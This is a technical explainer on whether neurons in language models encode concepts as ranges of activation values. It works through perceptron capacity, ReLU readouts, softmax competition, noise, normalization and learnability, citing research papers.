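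Physicists estimated its capacity with the replica method, a technique from the study of disordered magnets. The simplest version assumes replica symmetry, which roughly means that all the weight settings that solve the task form a single group. If u has a standard normal distribution and d(u) is its distance from the nearest value that gives the right answer, the capacity is:

α = 1 / E[d(u)²]

For a unit with one cut-off at zero, d(u) is the size of u on the wrong side and 0 on the right side, so the average of d(u)² is 1/2, which gives Cover's capacity of 2. For the reversed wedge, the average reaches its minimum of about 0.095 when γ is about 1.2, which gives a capacity of about 10.5.

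This first estimate can't be right, because it exceeds the ceiling of 5.3 for three cut-offs. The error comes from assuming replica symmetry. A later calculation that allowed the solutions to split into separate groups lowered the estimate to about 4.8, which is still more than twice the capacity of an ordinary unit.

The benefit also depends on the width of the wedge. *Correlated patterns in non-monotonic graded-response perceptrons* found that the strength of the correlation between inputs did not affect the maximum capacity, but that the capacity stayed at 2 when the wedge was narrow and the correlation was strong.

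A unit that outputs the sign of a sine wave has many more ranges. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2025) calculated its capacity as a function of the frequency λ in *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*. The capacity stays close to 2 until λ approaches 2, then rises without limit. The researchers started from a model of a quantum perceptron but attribute the gain entirely to the shape of the activation function, which an ordinary computer could reproduce.

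Capacity could plausibly rise without limit because a higher frequency means more cut-offs, but the calculation assumes replica symmetry and probably overstates the rate. At λ = 20, the formula from Benatti and colleagues gives about 65 examples per weight, but only about 50 cut-offs lie within four standard deviations of zero, and the ceiling for 50 cut-offs is about 10 examples per weight. They leave the effects of noise and broken replica symmetry to later work, and they expect overfitting to become a problem at high frequencies.

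Non-monotonic units can also increase how much a whole network stores. A Hopfield network is a memory made of interconnected neurons that settles into stored patterns. With ordinary units, it can store about 0.138 patterns per neuron. According to *Retrieval Phase Diagrams of Non-monotonic Hopfield Networks*, a stepwise non-monotonic response raises this to as much as 0.211, about 50% more.

A unit's weights must contain enough information to specify the labels, however many ranges the unit has. Györgyi gives a capacity of about 0.83 for a unit with one cut-off and weights that can only be +1 or −1. N such weights hold N bits, so no fixed set of cut-offs could raise the capacity above 1.

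### Many labels in one number

Weights with many more bits make much larger savings possible. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that a ReLU network can memorize the labels of N points with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the points are not too close together. Most earlier constructions needed a number of parameters at least proportional to N.

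Their network first projects the points onto a line and scales it so that any two points are at least 2 apart. It then divides the line into about √N stretches with about √N points each. For every stretch, the weights contain two very long whole numbers, one listing the positions of the points and the other listing their labels in the same order. For each input, the network selects the two numbers for its stretch and passes them on as activations. The remaining layers use a technique called bit extraction to go through the list of positions, find the one that matches the input, and output its label.

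The packed labels are an extreme form of range code. Suppose a stretch has four points with the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. Written as the binary fraction 0.1011, they become the number 0.6875. The first label is 1 whenever this number is at least 0.5, so one cut-off is enough to recover it. The second label is 1 when the number is between 0.25 and 0.5 or between 0.75 and 1. The third label is 1 in four separate ranges, the fourth in eight, and the k-th in 2^(k−1).

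A readout with separate cut-offs for every range would quickly become enormous, but a deep network can create the ranges by folding. The triangle function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from 0.5 to 1. Each further application of the function to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so ten applications produce 512. The folding needs only a few neurons per layer, and the whole network is 12 neurons wide.

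The network needs more depth and precision to use fewer parameters. It has about √N layers, and its weights need about √N bits each. For a million yes/no labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that means about 1,000 parameters with 1,000 bits each, so storing the labels still takes about a million bits in total.

Vardi and colleagues also proved that the long numbers are unavoidable. A network with W parameters of B bits each can memorize at most on the order of WB + W log W arbitrary labels, and about N/B parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. At a fixed precision, such as 16 bits, the number of parameters needed is therefore again almost proportional to N. The activation that carries the packed labels needs the same precision as the weights. With 1,000 labels in one number, the last label depends on the thousandth binary digit.

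## What does it cost to read a middle range?

Any efficiency gained from activation ranges depends on a later computation that can pick out a middle range. A single ReLU neuron can't do this. Its weighted sum changes in proportion to the activation a it reads, and ReLU never turns a rise into a fall, so its output can only rise or only fall as a grows. The network has to combine more parts to pick out a middle range, and the extra computation needed depends on how sharp the range's edges are and where in the network the readout happens.

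### From a cut-off to a range

A cut-off costs nothing extra, because the later neuron's bias supplies it, but even the cheapest response to a middle value needs one bend. For a peak at c, it is:

peak(a) = a − 2 · ReLU(a − c)

The second term is 0 up to c, so the response rises with a slope of 1. Beyond c, the second term grows twice as fast as the first, so the response falls with a slope of −1. For the recipe neuron, c = 0.3 gives a response of 0 on most text, 0.3 on recipes and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on tax law. A neuron in a later layer can then apply a cut-off of 0.15 to this response, which picks out activations between 0.15 and 0.45. The readout needs one extra neuron to compute ReLU(a − 0.3), because a is already in the residual stream.

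This response is strongest at exactly 0.3 and weaker for a recipe that happens to give 0.2. A network that needs the same full response throughout a range has to use more bends. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of ways to write algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, build a step from 0 to 1 out of two ReLUs. Subtracting a second step from the first gives a flat-topped detector for the range from l to u, with slopes of width e:

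R(a) = [ReLU(a − l) − ReLU(a − l − e) − ReLU(a − u + e) + ReLU(a − u)] / e

R is 0 up to l, climbs to 1 at l + e, stays there until u − e and is back at 0 from u onwards. For l = 0.2, u = 0.4 and e = 0.05, dividing by e means multiplying each of the four terms by 20:

| a | 20 · ReLU(a − 0.2) | 20 · ReLU(a − 0.25) | 20 · ReLU(a − 0.35) | 20 · ReLU(a − 0.4) | R(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
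| 0.225 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The detector outputs zero for tax law only because four fairly large numbers cancel (12 − 11 − 9 + 8 = 0). An activation that falls on a slope, such as 0.225, produces an intermediate output. Narrower slopes make such outputs rarer, but halving the slope width e doubles the weights.

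*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) shows that the minimum size of the weights one hidden layer of ReLUs needs to produce a function of one variable depends mainly on the function's total change in slope. The single peak changes slope once, by 2. The flat-topped detector changes slope four times, by 20 each time, for a total of 80. A detector for the recipe neuron could have less steep sides, because few texts give the neuron activations between its typical values. With sides 0.2 wide, the total is 20. So reading a range takes large weights when other meanings are close to its edges, and fairly small ones when there are gaps around it.

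### Several ranges

Suppose a response has to exceed a cut-off in k separate ranges and stay below it everywhere else. As a grows, the response must rise and fall k times, which makes 2k moves in alternating directions. Between each move and the next the slope has to change sign, so there are at least 2k − 1 bends. A ReLU neuron in a single hidden layer can bend the response at only one value of a, so the layer needs at least 2k − 1 neurons. That number is enough if the next layer can also read a directly. For two ranges, three neurons give:

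a − 2 · ReLU(a − 1) + 2 · ReLU(a − 2) − 2 · ReLU(a − 3)

This is 0 at a = 0, 2 and 4, and it peaks at 1 and 3.

Later layers in a network can bend a response that earlier layers have already bent. Telgarsky (2015) used this in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* to show how much depth can reduce the number of units a network needs. The peak function with c = 1/2 folds the scale from 0 to 1 in the middle, so activations of 0.25 and 0.75 both give 0.25. The next layer folds the result at 1/4, the one after that at 1/8, and so on.

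| Activation | After the fold at 1/2 | After the fold at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each further fold doubles the number of peaks, so ten folds make 512, and a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 neurons to match them. A transformer could in principle produce them with ten neurons, one in each of ten successive layers, because the stream carries the running value and each neuron only has to add its −2 · ReLU term. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) proves the same doubling for any continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the fold doesn't have to be a triangle.

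A shallow network can need many neurons even to get an approximate answer. Telgarsky considered evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. With 2²³ points, about 8.4 million, any network of two layers with at most 512 neurons each gets at least a sixth of the labels wrong. A network that uses folding gets them all right with two neurons in each of 46 layers. Each of Telgarsky's folds takes two layers because it restores the full height. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), Telgarsky's later lower bound also covers certain convolutional networks and boosted decision trees.

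Folding reduces the number of neurons but not the size of the weights. After ten folds of the kind in the table, each peak is only 1/1,024 high, so the weights have to multiply it by 1,024 before it counts as a clear yes. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) shows that no arrangement of layers avoids this. The paper measures the size of a ReLU network's weights, roughly, by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the products. It proves that extra layers can at most halve this total for a function of one variable. Ten folds at full height need a total of at least 2¹⁰ · (2¹⁰ − 1), about a million, however deep the network is. If the triangle that each layer applies is at most half the full height, repeating it creates no new peaks and only shrinks the old one.

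Three neurons in one layer are enough to read one or two ranges, so the exponential savings and exponential weights matter little there. Both arise in codes that divide an activation into hundreds of ranges.

### Where the cost falls in a transformer

Suppose the recipe neuron is in layer 10. A neuron in layer 11 can apply a cut-off to it directly. To detect a middle range, ReLU neurons in layer 11 first have to supply the bends in the response. Neurons in the same layer can't read each other's outputs, so the first neuron that can respond to recipes alone is in layer 12. Elhage and colleagues are referring to this difference when they write that a later neuron can't select a nonlinear feature "in a single step". The extra step and extra neurons are needed only once, though, because after layer 11 has written the decoded signal to a separate direction, every later layer can use it like any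 other feature.

Gated neurons, which most recent models use, can avoid the delay because they multiply two weighted sums. Suppose a gated neuron in layer 11 has the gate sum g = 20(a − 0.1) and the plain sum p = 0.5 − a. Its output, SiLU(g) · p, is −0.12 when the recipe neuron is at 0, 0.79 when it is at 0.3 and −4.2 when it is at 0.8. The output is positive only between 0.1 and 0.5, so a single neuron can read a middle range. However, this neuron also pushes hard against recipes whenever the text is about tax law, and if that hurt the network's predictions, another neuron would have to cancel the push. Both sums also contain a constant, which in a model whose feed-forward layers have no biases has to come from a part of the stream that hardly varies. Still, counts based on ReLU neurons overstate how many neurons a current model would need to read a single middle range.

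A range code lets one neuron represent both recipes and tax law, which would otherwise take two neurons. But reading the recipes takes at least one neuron in a later layer, so the network uses at least as many neurons in total. The code does save room in the residual stream, where the two topics share one direction until some layer decodes them.

Only a rescaling and the unembedding follow a neuron in the last layer, so no later neuron can decode it. The unembedding is a set of weights that turns the stream into one score per token. Leaving the rescaling aside, the score of "teaspoon" is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the neuron's activation, a. If the neuron raises that score at 0.3, it raises it more at 0.8.

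### Three doubts about nonlinear compression

Elhage and colleagues, who devised the scheme for packing two numbers x and y into one number t, give three reasons to doubt that models use such codes pervasively.

They mainly argue that most of a network's computation is linear, so a model has to unpack a nonlinear code before it can compute with the contents in the normal way. They infer that packing is worthwhile only to save space in the stream over many layers, which agrees with the accounting above. But this argument is about storage, and the exclusive-or problem uses the range for computation. There, the neuron's activation is the sum s of two inputs, and s − 2 · ReLU(s − 1) is 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2, which is the correct answer. The network never recovers the two inputs and doesn't need to, because reading the range computes the answer directly.

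They also expect these codes to be hard to learn, since packing and unpacking may require finely tuned approximations of jumps that have to line up with each other. The packed code has jumps because values just below and just above 1/3 can stand for very different pairs of numbers. A neuron whose ranges have gaps between them needs no jump, as the gentle peak for recipes shows. The two halves of its code must still match, though, and this example doesn't show whether gradient descent would find them.

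The remaining doubt concerns the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues allow two neurons per line segment and arrive at 12 for each of the Z levels of x. With Z = 3, packing and unpacking together take 36 neurons before the scheme starts to beat linear compression. One neuron per bend gives a much lower figure. The packing side needs a staircase in x with two steps, which has four bends, and y simply adds on. The unpacking side needs a staircase S(t) that climbs from 0 to 1 at t = 1/3 and to 2 at t = 2/3. That is four more bends, and both estimates follow from it:

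y = 3t − S(t), x = (S(t) + 0.5) / 3

For t = 0.4, S is 1, so y = 0.2 and x = 0.5. The total is eight neurons, provided y and t can also pass through the stream unchanged.

Features that are simply on or off are cheaper still. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the network can store t = 2x + y, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two ReLUs with small weights unpack it:

x = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2), y = t − 2x

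Here y has a range code, since it is on at 1 and 3 and off at 0 and 2. The alternative is superposition that stores the two features with opposite signs, as x − y, which also takes two neurons to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the error of this alternative when each feature is on with probability p. When both are on, they cancel and both are read as off, so the expected error is 2p², compared with p for keeping one feature and dropping the other. With p = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 and 0.1. The range code makes no error with the same number of ReLUs, so the neuron count is not an argument against it for two on/off features.

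The advantage shifts from range codes to superposition as features become rarer and more numerous. At p = 0.001 the loss from the shared sign is only 0.000002, so a range code can improve on it very little. Packing ten on/off features into one number takes 1,024 values, and the feature in the last binary place switches at every step. Reading that feature with one hidden layer takes 1,022 bends. Superposition can instead spread features over many dimensions, where the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a single neuron can read a feature from its direction. Elhage and colleagues say that one hidden dimension with features that are always active is an unfair test of superposition. They suspect that scale favors superposition in large models, but they call this an intuition and leave open that nonlinear compression might be competitive.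 Their objection is strong against packing many features into one neuron but much weaker against an occasional neuron with two or three ranges.

### Ranges from competing outputs

The last layer can read a middle range because the model turns that layer's scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. An output's probability therefore depends on all the scores, and it can fall while the output's own score is rising.

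Suppose there are four possible outputs, numbered c = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The neuron adds 2ca to the score of output c, and the output has a fixed bias of −c²:

score(c) = 2ca − c² = a² − (a − c)²

The term a² is the same for all four outputs, so the highest score belongs to the c nearest to a.

| Output c | Score at a = 1.1 | Probability | Score at a = 2.9 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 0 | 0.02% |
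| 1 | 1.2 | 56% | 4.8 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 25% | 7.6 | 30% |
| 3 | −2.4 | 2% | 8.4 | 68% |

Between the two activations, the score of output 1 rises from 1.2 to 4.8, but its probability drops from 56% to 2% because the scores of outputs 2 and 3 rise more. Each middle output gets its own range without extra neurons. Larger weights sharpen the ranges. If all the scores are five times as large, output 1 has a probability of 98% at a = 1.1.

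Nothing about this is special to four outputs or to these particular scores. Let m be the rate at which an output's score rises with a (here 2c), and let m̄ be the average of these rates, weighted by the current probabilities. Then the output's probability P changes at the rate:

dP/da = P · (m − m̄)

As a grows, probability moves towards the outputs with the highest rates, so the average rate m̄ rises. An output's probability rises while its rate is above m̄ and falls once m̄ exceeds that rate. Only the outputs with the highest and lowest rates have no peak.

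In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove a version of this for steering, where a researcher adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream to make a model express some concept. Their proof is for a simplified language model, but they saw the same pattern in eleven real ones. As they steered harder towards "evil" or "joy", for instance, the probability of most tokens they tracked rose to a peak and then fell, while that of a few kept rising.

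This complicates the test for a range code. The tokens that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tracked were related to the concept they were steering towards. Many of these tokens peaked in probability, but the share of outputs expressing the concept mostly kept climbing until it levelled off, so the concept itself had a graded code. One word for joy may simply be replaced by a stronger one. If an intervention on a neuron makes the probability of "teaspoon" rise and fall, that is therefore weak evidence of a range for recipes. The evidence is much stronger if recipe words as a group are replaced by words about something else.

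Dates are a natural case for this kind of competition because the candidates are mutually exclusive and ordered. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) examined a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b whose activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The prompt named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the model had to supply the decade. Fixing this neuron alone at different values changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. However, layer 19 is not the model's last layer, so later neurons may contribute to this change.

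Competition also has requirements, most importantly the biases. Without the −c² terms, output 3 has the highest score for every positive a and output 0 for every negative a, so outputs 1 and 2 never lead, and their probabilities never exceed 28%. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) describes the same effect in any number of dimensions, where the region in which an output wins can be bounded only if the softmax layer has a bias term. When the rates are evenly spaced, as they are here, a middle output can win only if its bias is above the average of its two neighbours' biases. Output 1 meets this condition, since −1 is above the average of 0 and −4.

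GPT-2 adds a bias in its final normalization step, which acts as a fixed addition to each token's score, and BERT has two more biases near its output, as *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) describes. Other neurons can also supply fixed additions, because their contributions to the scores on any given text stay the same while a varies. But those contributions differ from text to text, so the ranges shift too. Consistent with this, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the position of a token's peak depends on the context.

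A second restriction is that each output can win in only one unbroken interval of activations, so no output can win at 1 and 3 but lose at 2. With two outputs, competition gives only a single cut-off, so it can't answer exclusive-or with yes and no. At least three outputs must compete for one of them to win in a middle range. The competition also happens after the last layer, so it doesn't create a separate "recipe" feature that the network could combine with anything else while processing the same token.

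Softmax inside an attention layer can get around this last problem. An attention layer scores the tokens it can see, turns the scores into weights with softmax and returns a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. Yang and colleagues describe a lookup in which the current token supplies a number q and the token at position j gets the score 2qj − j². This is the same formula as before, so the score is highest at j = q and lower by 1 at the neighbouring positions. If a neuron's activation served as q, each range of activations would retrieve the contents of a different position, which later layers could use as an ordinary feature. The result is a blend of positions unless the scores are large, just as output 1 had only 56% of the probability above. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) gives bounds on the error. The construction also requires every token to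 carry both j and j², and each position to hold the information that its range should retrieve. The construction proves that a transformer can turn activation ranges into separate features without any range-detecting neurons, but Yang and colleagues wrote the weights by hand, so it is not evidence that trained models do this.

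## What do noise, rescaling and overlapping concepts do to such a code?

The readouts described so far all receive the neuron's exact activation. In a working network, other signals add errors to that number, normalization rescales it, and two concepts can drive the neuron at once. These effects also degrade graded codes, but usually less.

### Noise

The scheme that packs x and y into one number t gives x one of Z levels, and the decoder multiplies t by Z, so an error of size s in t becomes an error of Zs in y. If y is close to 0 or 1, the same error can move t into an adjacent level, and then both variables come out wrong.

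With Z = 3, the values x = 0.5 and y = 0.98 give t = 0.66. An error of 0.01 raises t to 0.67, and multiplying by 3 gives 2.01. The decoder then returns x = 0.83 and y = 0.01.

If x and y are uniformly distributed, so is t. There are Z − 1 boundaries inside its range, so an error of size s crosses one with probability (Z − 1)s. A crossing moves the estimate of x by 1/Z and the estimate of y by 1 − Zs. Ignoring a tiny effect at the ends of the scale, the expected squared error is:

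1/(12Z²) + (1 − Zs)(Zs)² + (Z − 1)s · [(1 − Zs)² + 1/Z²]

The first term comes from rounding x to a level, the second from ordinary errors in y, and the third from crossings. For s = 0.01:

| Code | Error in y away from boundaries | Chance that x changes level | Squared error without noise | Squared error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed, Z = 3 | 0.03 | 2% | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Packed, Z = 10 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.084 |
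| Graded code for x, guessing y | y not stored | no levels | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In the graded code, an error of 0.01 in the activation causes an error of 0.01 in x, which adds only 0.0001 to the squared error. Noise of 1% removes the whole advantage of the packed code with ten levels. The best number of levels with this much noise is three, and even with a tenth of the noise it is only six.

Concepts that are either on or off do better, because the gaps between their levels absorb errors. The recipe detector that accepts activations from 0.15 to 0.45 tolerates an error of 0.15 in either direction. If the neuron encoded only tax law, a cut-off of 0.4 would tolerate an error of 0.4. With normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the range detector misses about 13% of recipes, while the single cut-off misses about 0.003% of tax-law texts.

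Interference from other features could easily produce noise of this size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* splits any linear reading of the stream into signal, cross-talk and a remainder. The cross-talk is the sum of the strengths of all other active features, each multiplied by that feature's overlap with the reading direction. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 coordinates typically overlap by about 1/64, so if 40 other features were active, each with a strength of 1, the cross-talk would have a standard deviation of √40/64, or about 0.1. Trained networks may have less cross-talk than random directions would give, since Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models often assigned perpendicular directions to features that tended to occur together.

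In superposition, a ReLU with a negative bias can filter out this cross-talk, but it also shrinks real signals a little. A range code can't filter out as much, because a small value such as 0.3 has its own meaning.

Dropout adds noise during training by setting a random share of the numbers in a layer to zero and scaling up the rest to compensate. When it removes 10% of the coordinates a neuron writes to, the reading varies by about 0.5% if the signal is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, but by about 11% if the signal sits on only ten. Dropout therefore favors spreading the signal out, but does little to prevent a neuron from using two or three ranges. Many recent language models don't use it.

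Low-precision arithmetic rounds every number. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has a spacing of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1, so rounding shifts an activation in that range by at most 0.002. The spacing grows with the size of the number, reaching 0.25 between 32 and 64. Adding 0.3 to a coordinate of 40 therefore raises it by 0.25, and adding 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Such errors partly cancel when a signal is spread over many coordinates. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, ran most of 18 models in 16-bit formats and reports that precision affected the geometric measurements only in about the third significant figure, although it could flip the choice between nearly tied output tokens. Rounding is thus enough to spoil a code that separates meanings by very small differences in activation, but not one that leaves wide gaps between them.

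Networks also seem to remove some noise. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how much the stream changed near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect in six language models. The models were more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two, which fits the idea that they protect features and suppress interference.

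This weakens the noise objection but doesn't remove it. An error along the direction that a reader uses looks the same as a change in the neuron's activation, so no filter can recognize it as noise from its direction. A flat-topped range detector still corrects small errors of this kind, since it gives the same output for 0.28 and 0.32.

### Rescaling

The rescaling before each layer, called normalization, divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the usual formula:

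LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the stream's coordinates and σ is their standard deviation, while γ and β are learned and are the same for every input. RMSNorm, a common variant, does not subtract the mean. The network can absorb everything except the division by σ into neighbouring weights.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) show in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* that this division lets unrelated content change what a component reads from the stream. Even if the component needs only one part of the stream, it receives that part divided by the length of the whole stream.

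Let the recipe neuron's output vector have length 1, and let everything else in the stream be perpendicular to it. In a plain context the rest of the stream has length 3, and in a busy context it has length 8. Leaving out constant factors, the reader receives a/√(a² + 9) or a/√(a² + 64):

| Topic | Activation | Reading in the plain context | Reading in the busy context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.3 | 0.0995 | 0.0375 |
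| Tax law | 0.8 | 0.258 | 0.0995 |

Tax law in the busy context gives exactly the same reading as a recipe in the plain one. The ranges are fixed at the neuron but shift with context at the reader, so a reader that receives only this number cannot distinguish the two topics.

A graded code for French would also give lower readings in the busy context, but more French would still produce a higher reading within each context. A code that uses positive values for one concept and negative values for another is even more robust to rescaling, because dividing by a positive number never changes the sign.

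Fixed cut-offs can separate recipes from tax law in every context only if the lowest reading for tax law is above the highest for recipes. In this example, the longest stream must be less than about 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7 times as long as the shortest. In general, the ratio between neighbouring levels must be larger than the ratio between the longest and shortest streams.

Measured lengths mostly meet this condition. Guda found that the length at the last token varied by only about 2–4% across 40 similar prompts. In models trained on addition, Menary and colleagues found a spread of at most about ±20% in 90% of cases, so lengths within that range can differ by a factor of up to 1.5. They also found that attention switched to a different token in about 1% of cases when they changed the lengths by up to 10%.

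The first token is an exception. According to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), its residual stream vector in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B is about 14 times as long as those of later tokens. But in those tests the first token was always the same start-of-text marker, so there was no recipe there to detect.

The stream also gets longer from layer to layer, exponentially according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers a simpler case, in which every layer adds an independent vector of equal length. Even then, the stream's length grows roughly as √L over L layers, so a reader after 40 layers receives half as much as a reader after ten. Training can fit each reader's weights to its own layer, so this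 growth does not harm a range code. The ranges move only when the stream's length differs between texts at the same layer.

A coarse code can therefore tolerate some error, but a finely packed one can tolerate very little. At t = 0.8, a 4% change in scale shifts t by 0.032, which shifts y by 0.32 when Z = 10.

A network could make the readings more consistent by adding a large constant to the stream. With a constant coordinate of 30, the stream's lengths in the two contexts become about 30.15 and 31.05, so the readings differ by only 3%. But this shrinks the signal to as little as a tenth of its previous size, so the readers need larger weights. The extra length itself does little harm, since *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a layer's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale.

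Trained models contain such giant coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few that almost entirely determine the divisor and push all ordinary values towards zero. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) finds that erasing them strengthens the output of later layers. But they appear only on particular tokens, so they are not evidence that models use them to keep ranges fixed.

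It is also possible to make the cut-offs move with the ranges. If the stream contains a constant signal of strength 1, a neuron can use it in place of its own bias. Its weighted sum is then (a − 0.3)/N, where N is the length of the stream, and this changes sign at a = 0.3 whatever N is. Two such neurons give:

[ReLU(a) − 2 · ReLU(a − 0.3)] / N

The result is 0.3/N for recipes and −0.2/N for tax law, so the sign separates the topics in every context.

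The one-neuron detector, which takes *a* directly from the stream, doesn't have this property, because normalization affects the neuron's input but not the copy of *a* in the stream. If its weights are set for the plain context, tax law gives a total of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 there. In the busy context, the neuron's contribution shrinks from −1 to about −0.4, so the total is about +0.4 and the detector misclassifies tax law as a recipe.

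Finally, networks can work with a fixed divisor. Baroni and colleagues replaced σ in GPT-2 models with its average, one normalization step at a time, while fine-tuning the models. In the largest model, prediction error rose by only about 0.03. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reached similar losses with a different procedure that kept only the final normalization. In a model with no normalization, a fixed range of the neuron's activation stays fixed for every component that reads it.

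Guda concludes more broadly that models have to separate functions by direction because they can't do so by magnitude. This is true of the length of the whole stream, but it doesn't rule out range codes. Adding 0.3w or 0.8w to the same stream turns it by different amounts (about 6° and 15° in the plain context), and normalization preserves that difference.

### Overlapping concepts

Suppose a text contains both a recipe and a discussion of tax law. If each topic makes its usual contribution to the neuron's weighted sum, the activation is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. This is outside the recipe range, so the detector misses the recipe. If the network also used activations around 1.1 for chess, later layers would treat the text as being about chess.

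Giving each concept its own direction avoids this problem. If recipes add (1, 0) to the stream and tax law adds (0, 1), a text with both adds (1, 1), and the readout along each direction is still 1. Even if the directions overlap by 0.1, each readout is 1.1, which is above any reasonable cut-off.

Moving the levels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose concepts A and B push the activation to c and d, with 0 < c < d, and each concept has one unbroken range. A's range has to contain c and, if A and B can occur together, also c + d. But d lies between c and c + d, so it is in A's range too, and the network would detect A whenever B occurred alone. If c is negative and d is positive, c + d would have to be both negative and positive, which is impossible.

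When contributions add and each concept has a single range, the code is reliable only if no two concepts occur together. Without noise or rescaling, this condition is also sufficient, because the activation is then always either zero or the level of a single concept.

In practice, the code may work well enough if the concepts rarely occur together. If recipes and tax law each appear in 1% of texts, independently of each other, only one text in 10,000 contains both, and the network misses 1% of the recipes. Superposition with opposite signs has a similar weakness, as do less extreme arrangements. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the example of three features whose directions in a plane are 120° apart. A ReLU recovers any one of them exactly when it is active alone, but if all three are equally active, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active.

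A network can also give the combination of two concepts its own activation level, as the code t = 2x + y does for two on/off features. Ten concepts that can occur in any combination then need 1,024 levels, compared with 11 if at most one can occur at a time.

The extra level is sometimes useful. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports that small trained networks detect pairs of inputs by adding them on one neuron and applying a cut-off, as in ReLU(x + y − 1). The output is positive only when both inputs are 1. This is a threshold code because the sum is highest when both inputs are present.

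Many concepts exclude one another. Elhage and colleagues point out that very dense codes make the most sense for items that never occur together, such as movements towards targets so far apart that an animal can reach for only one. In a language model, the clearest case is the identity of the current token. Each position holds exactly one token, so a neuron that gave each of the ten digits its own level would never need to be at two levels at once.

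However, concepts that exclude each other in the world can still overlap in the network. The word "bank" in a given sentence usually means either a river bank or a financial institution, but the model may not yet have resolved which. With separate directions, it can represent both possibilities at half strength. On a shared scale, half of the signal for tax law is 0.4, which is in the range that the recipe detector responds to. To avoid this error, the network would have to resolve the ambiguity before writing to the neuron.

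There is no such uncertainty about the current token's identity at its own position, but attention can reintroduce the problem when it moves that information to other positions. Attention averages over tokens, so if 37.5% of the weight falls on a token with a signal of 0.8 and the rest on tokens with a signal of 0, the result is 0.3. A range code still works after this averaging only if nearly all the attention goes to a single token.

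## Would training find a code of this kind?

A few neurons can detect when another neuron's activation falls in a middle range, so a trained network has room for an occasional range code. Whether it contains one also depends on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Gradient descent can miss a good solution if no path of steadily falling error leads there from the starting weights.

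### Opposite pulls

With a peaked readout, which way an activation should move depends on which side of the peak it is on. The simplest recipe detector is a − 2 · ReLU(a − 0.3), whose response rises with the activation up to 0.3 and then falls. Early in training, two texts about tax law might give the neuron activations of 0.25 and 0.35. The detector's response to both is 0.25, but it should be 0. If the error is half the squared response, its gradient with respect to the activation is the response times the detector's slope. The gradient is 0.25 for the first text and −0.25 for the second, so gradient descent lowers the first activation and raises the second.

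Both activations depend on the same weights. Suppose the word "tax" gives one weight an input of 1 in each text, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first text changes the weight by −0.025 and the second by +0.025. These changes cancel, so the detector keeps misclassifying both texts as recipes. If the readout always rose with the activation, both texts would lower the weight.

Opposite pulls on the weights do no harm when they move activations towards the peak. Recipes with activations of 0.2 and 0.4 pull the weights in opposite directions, which is how a network settles on any intermediate target value. The difficulty comes from texts whose activations have to move away from the peak, because they can move in either direction.

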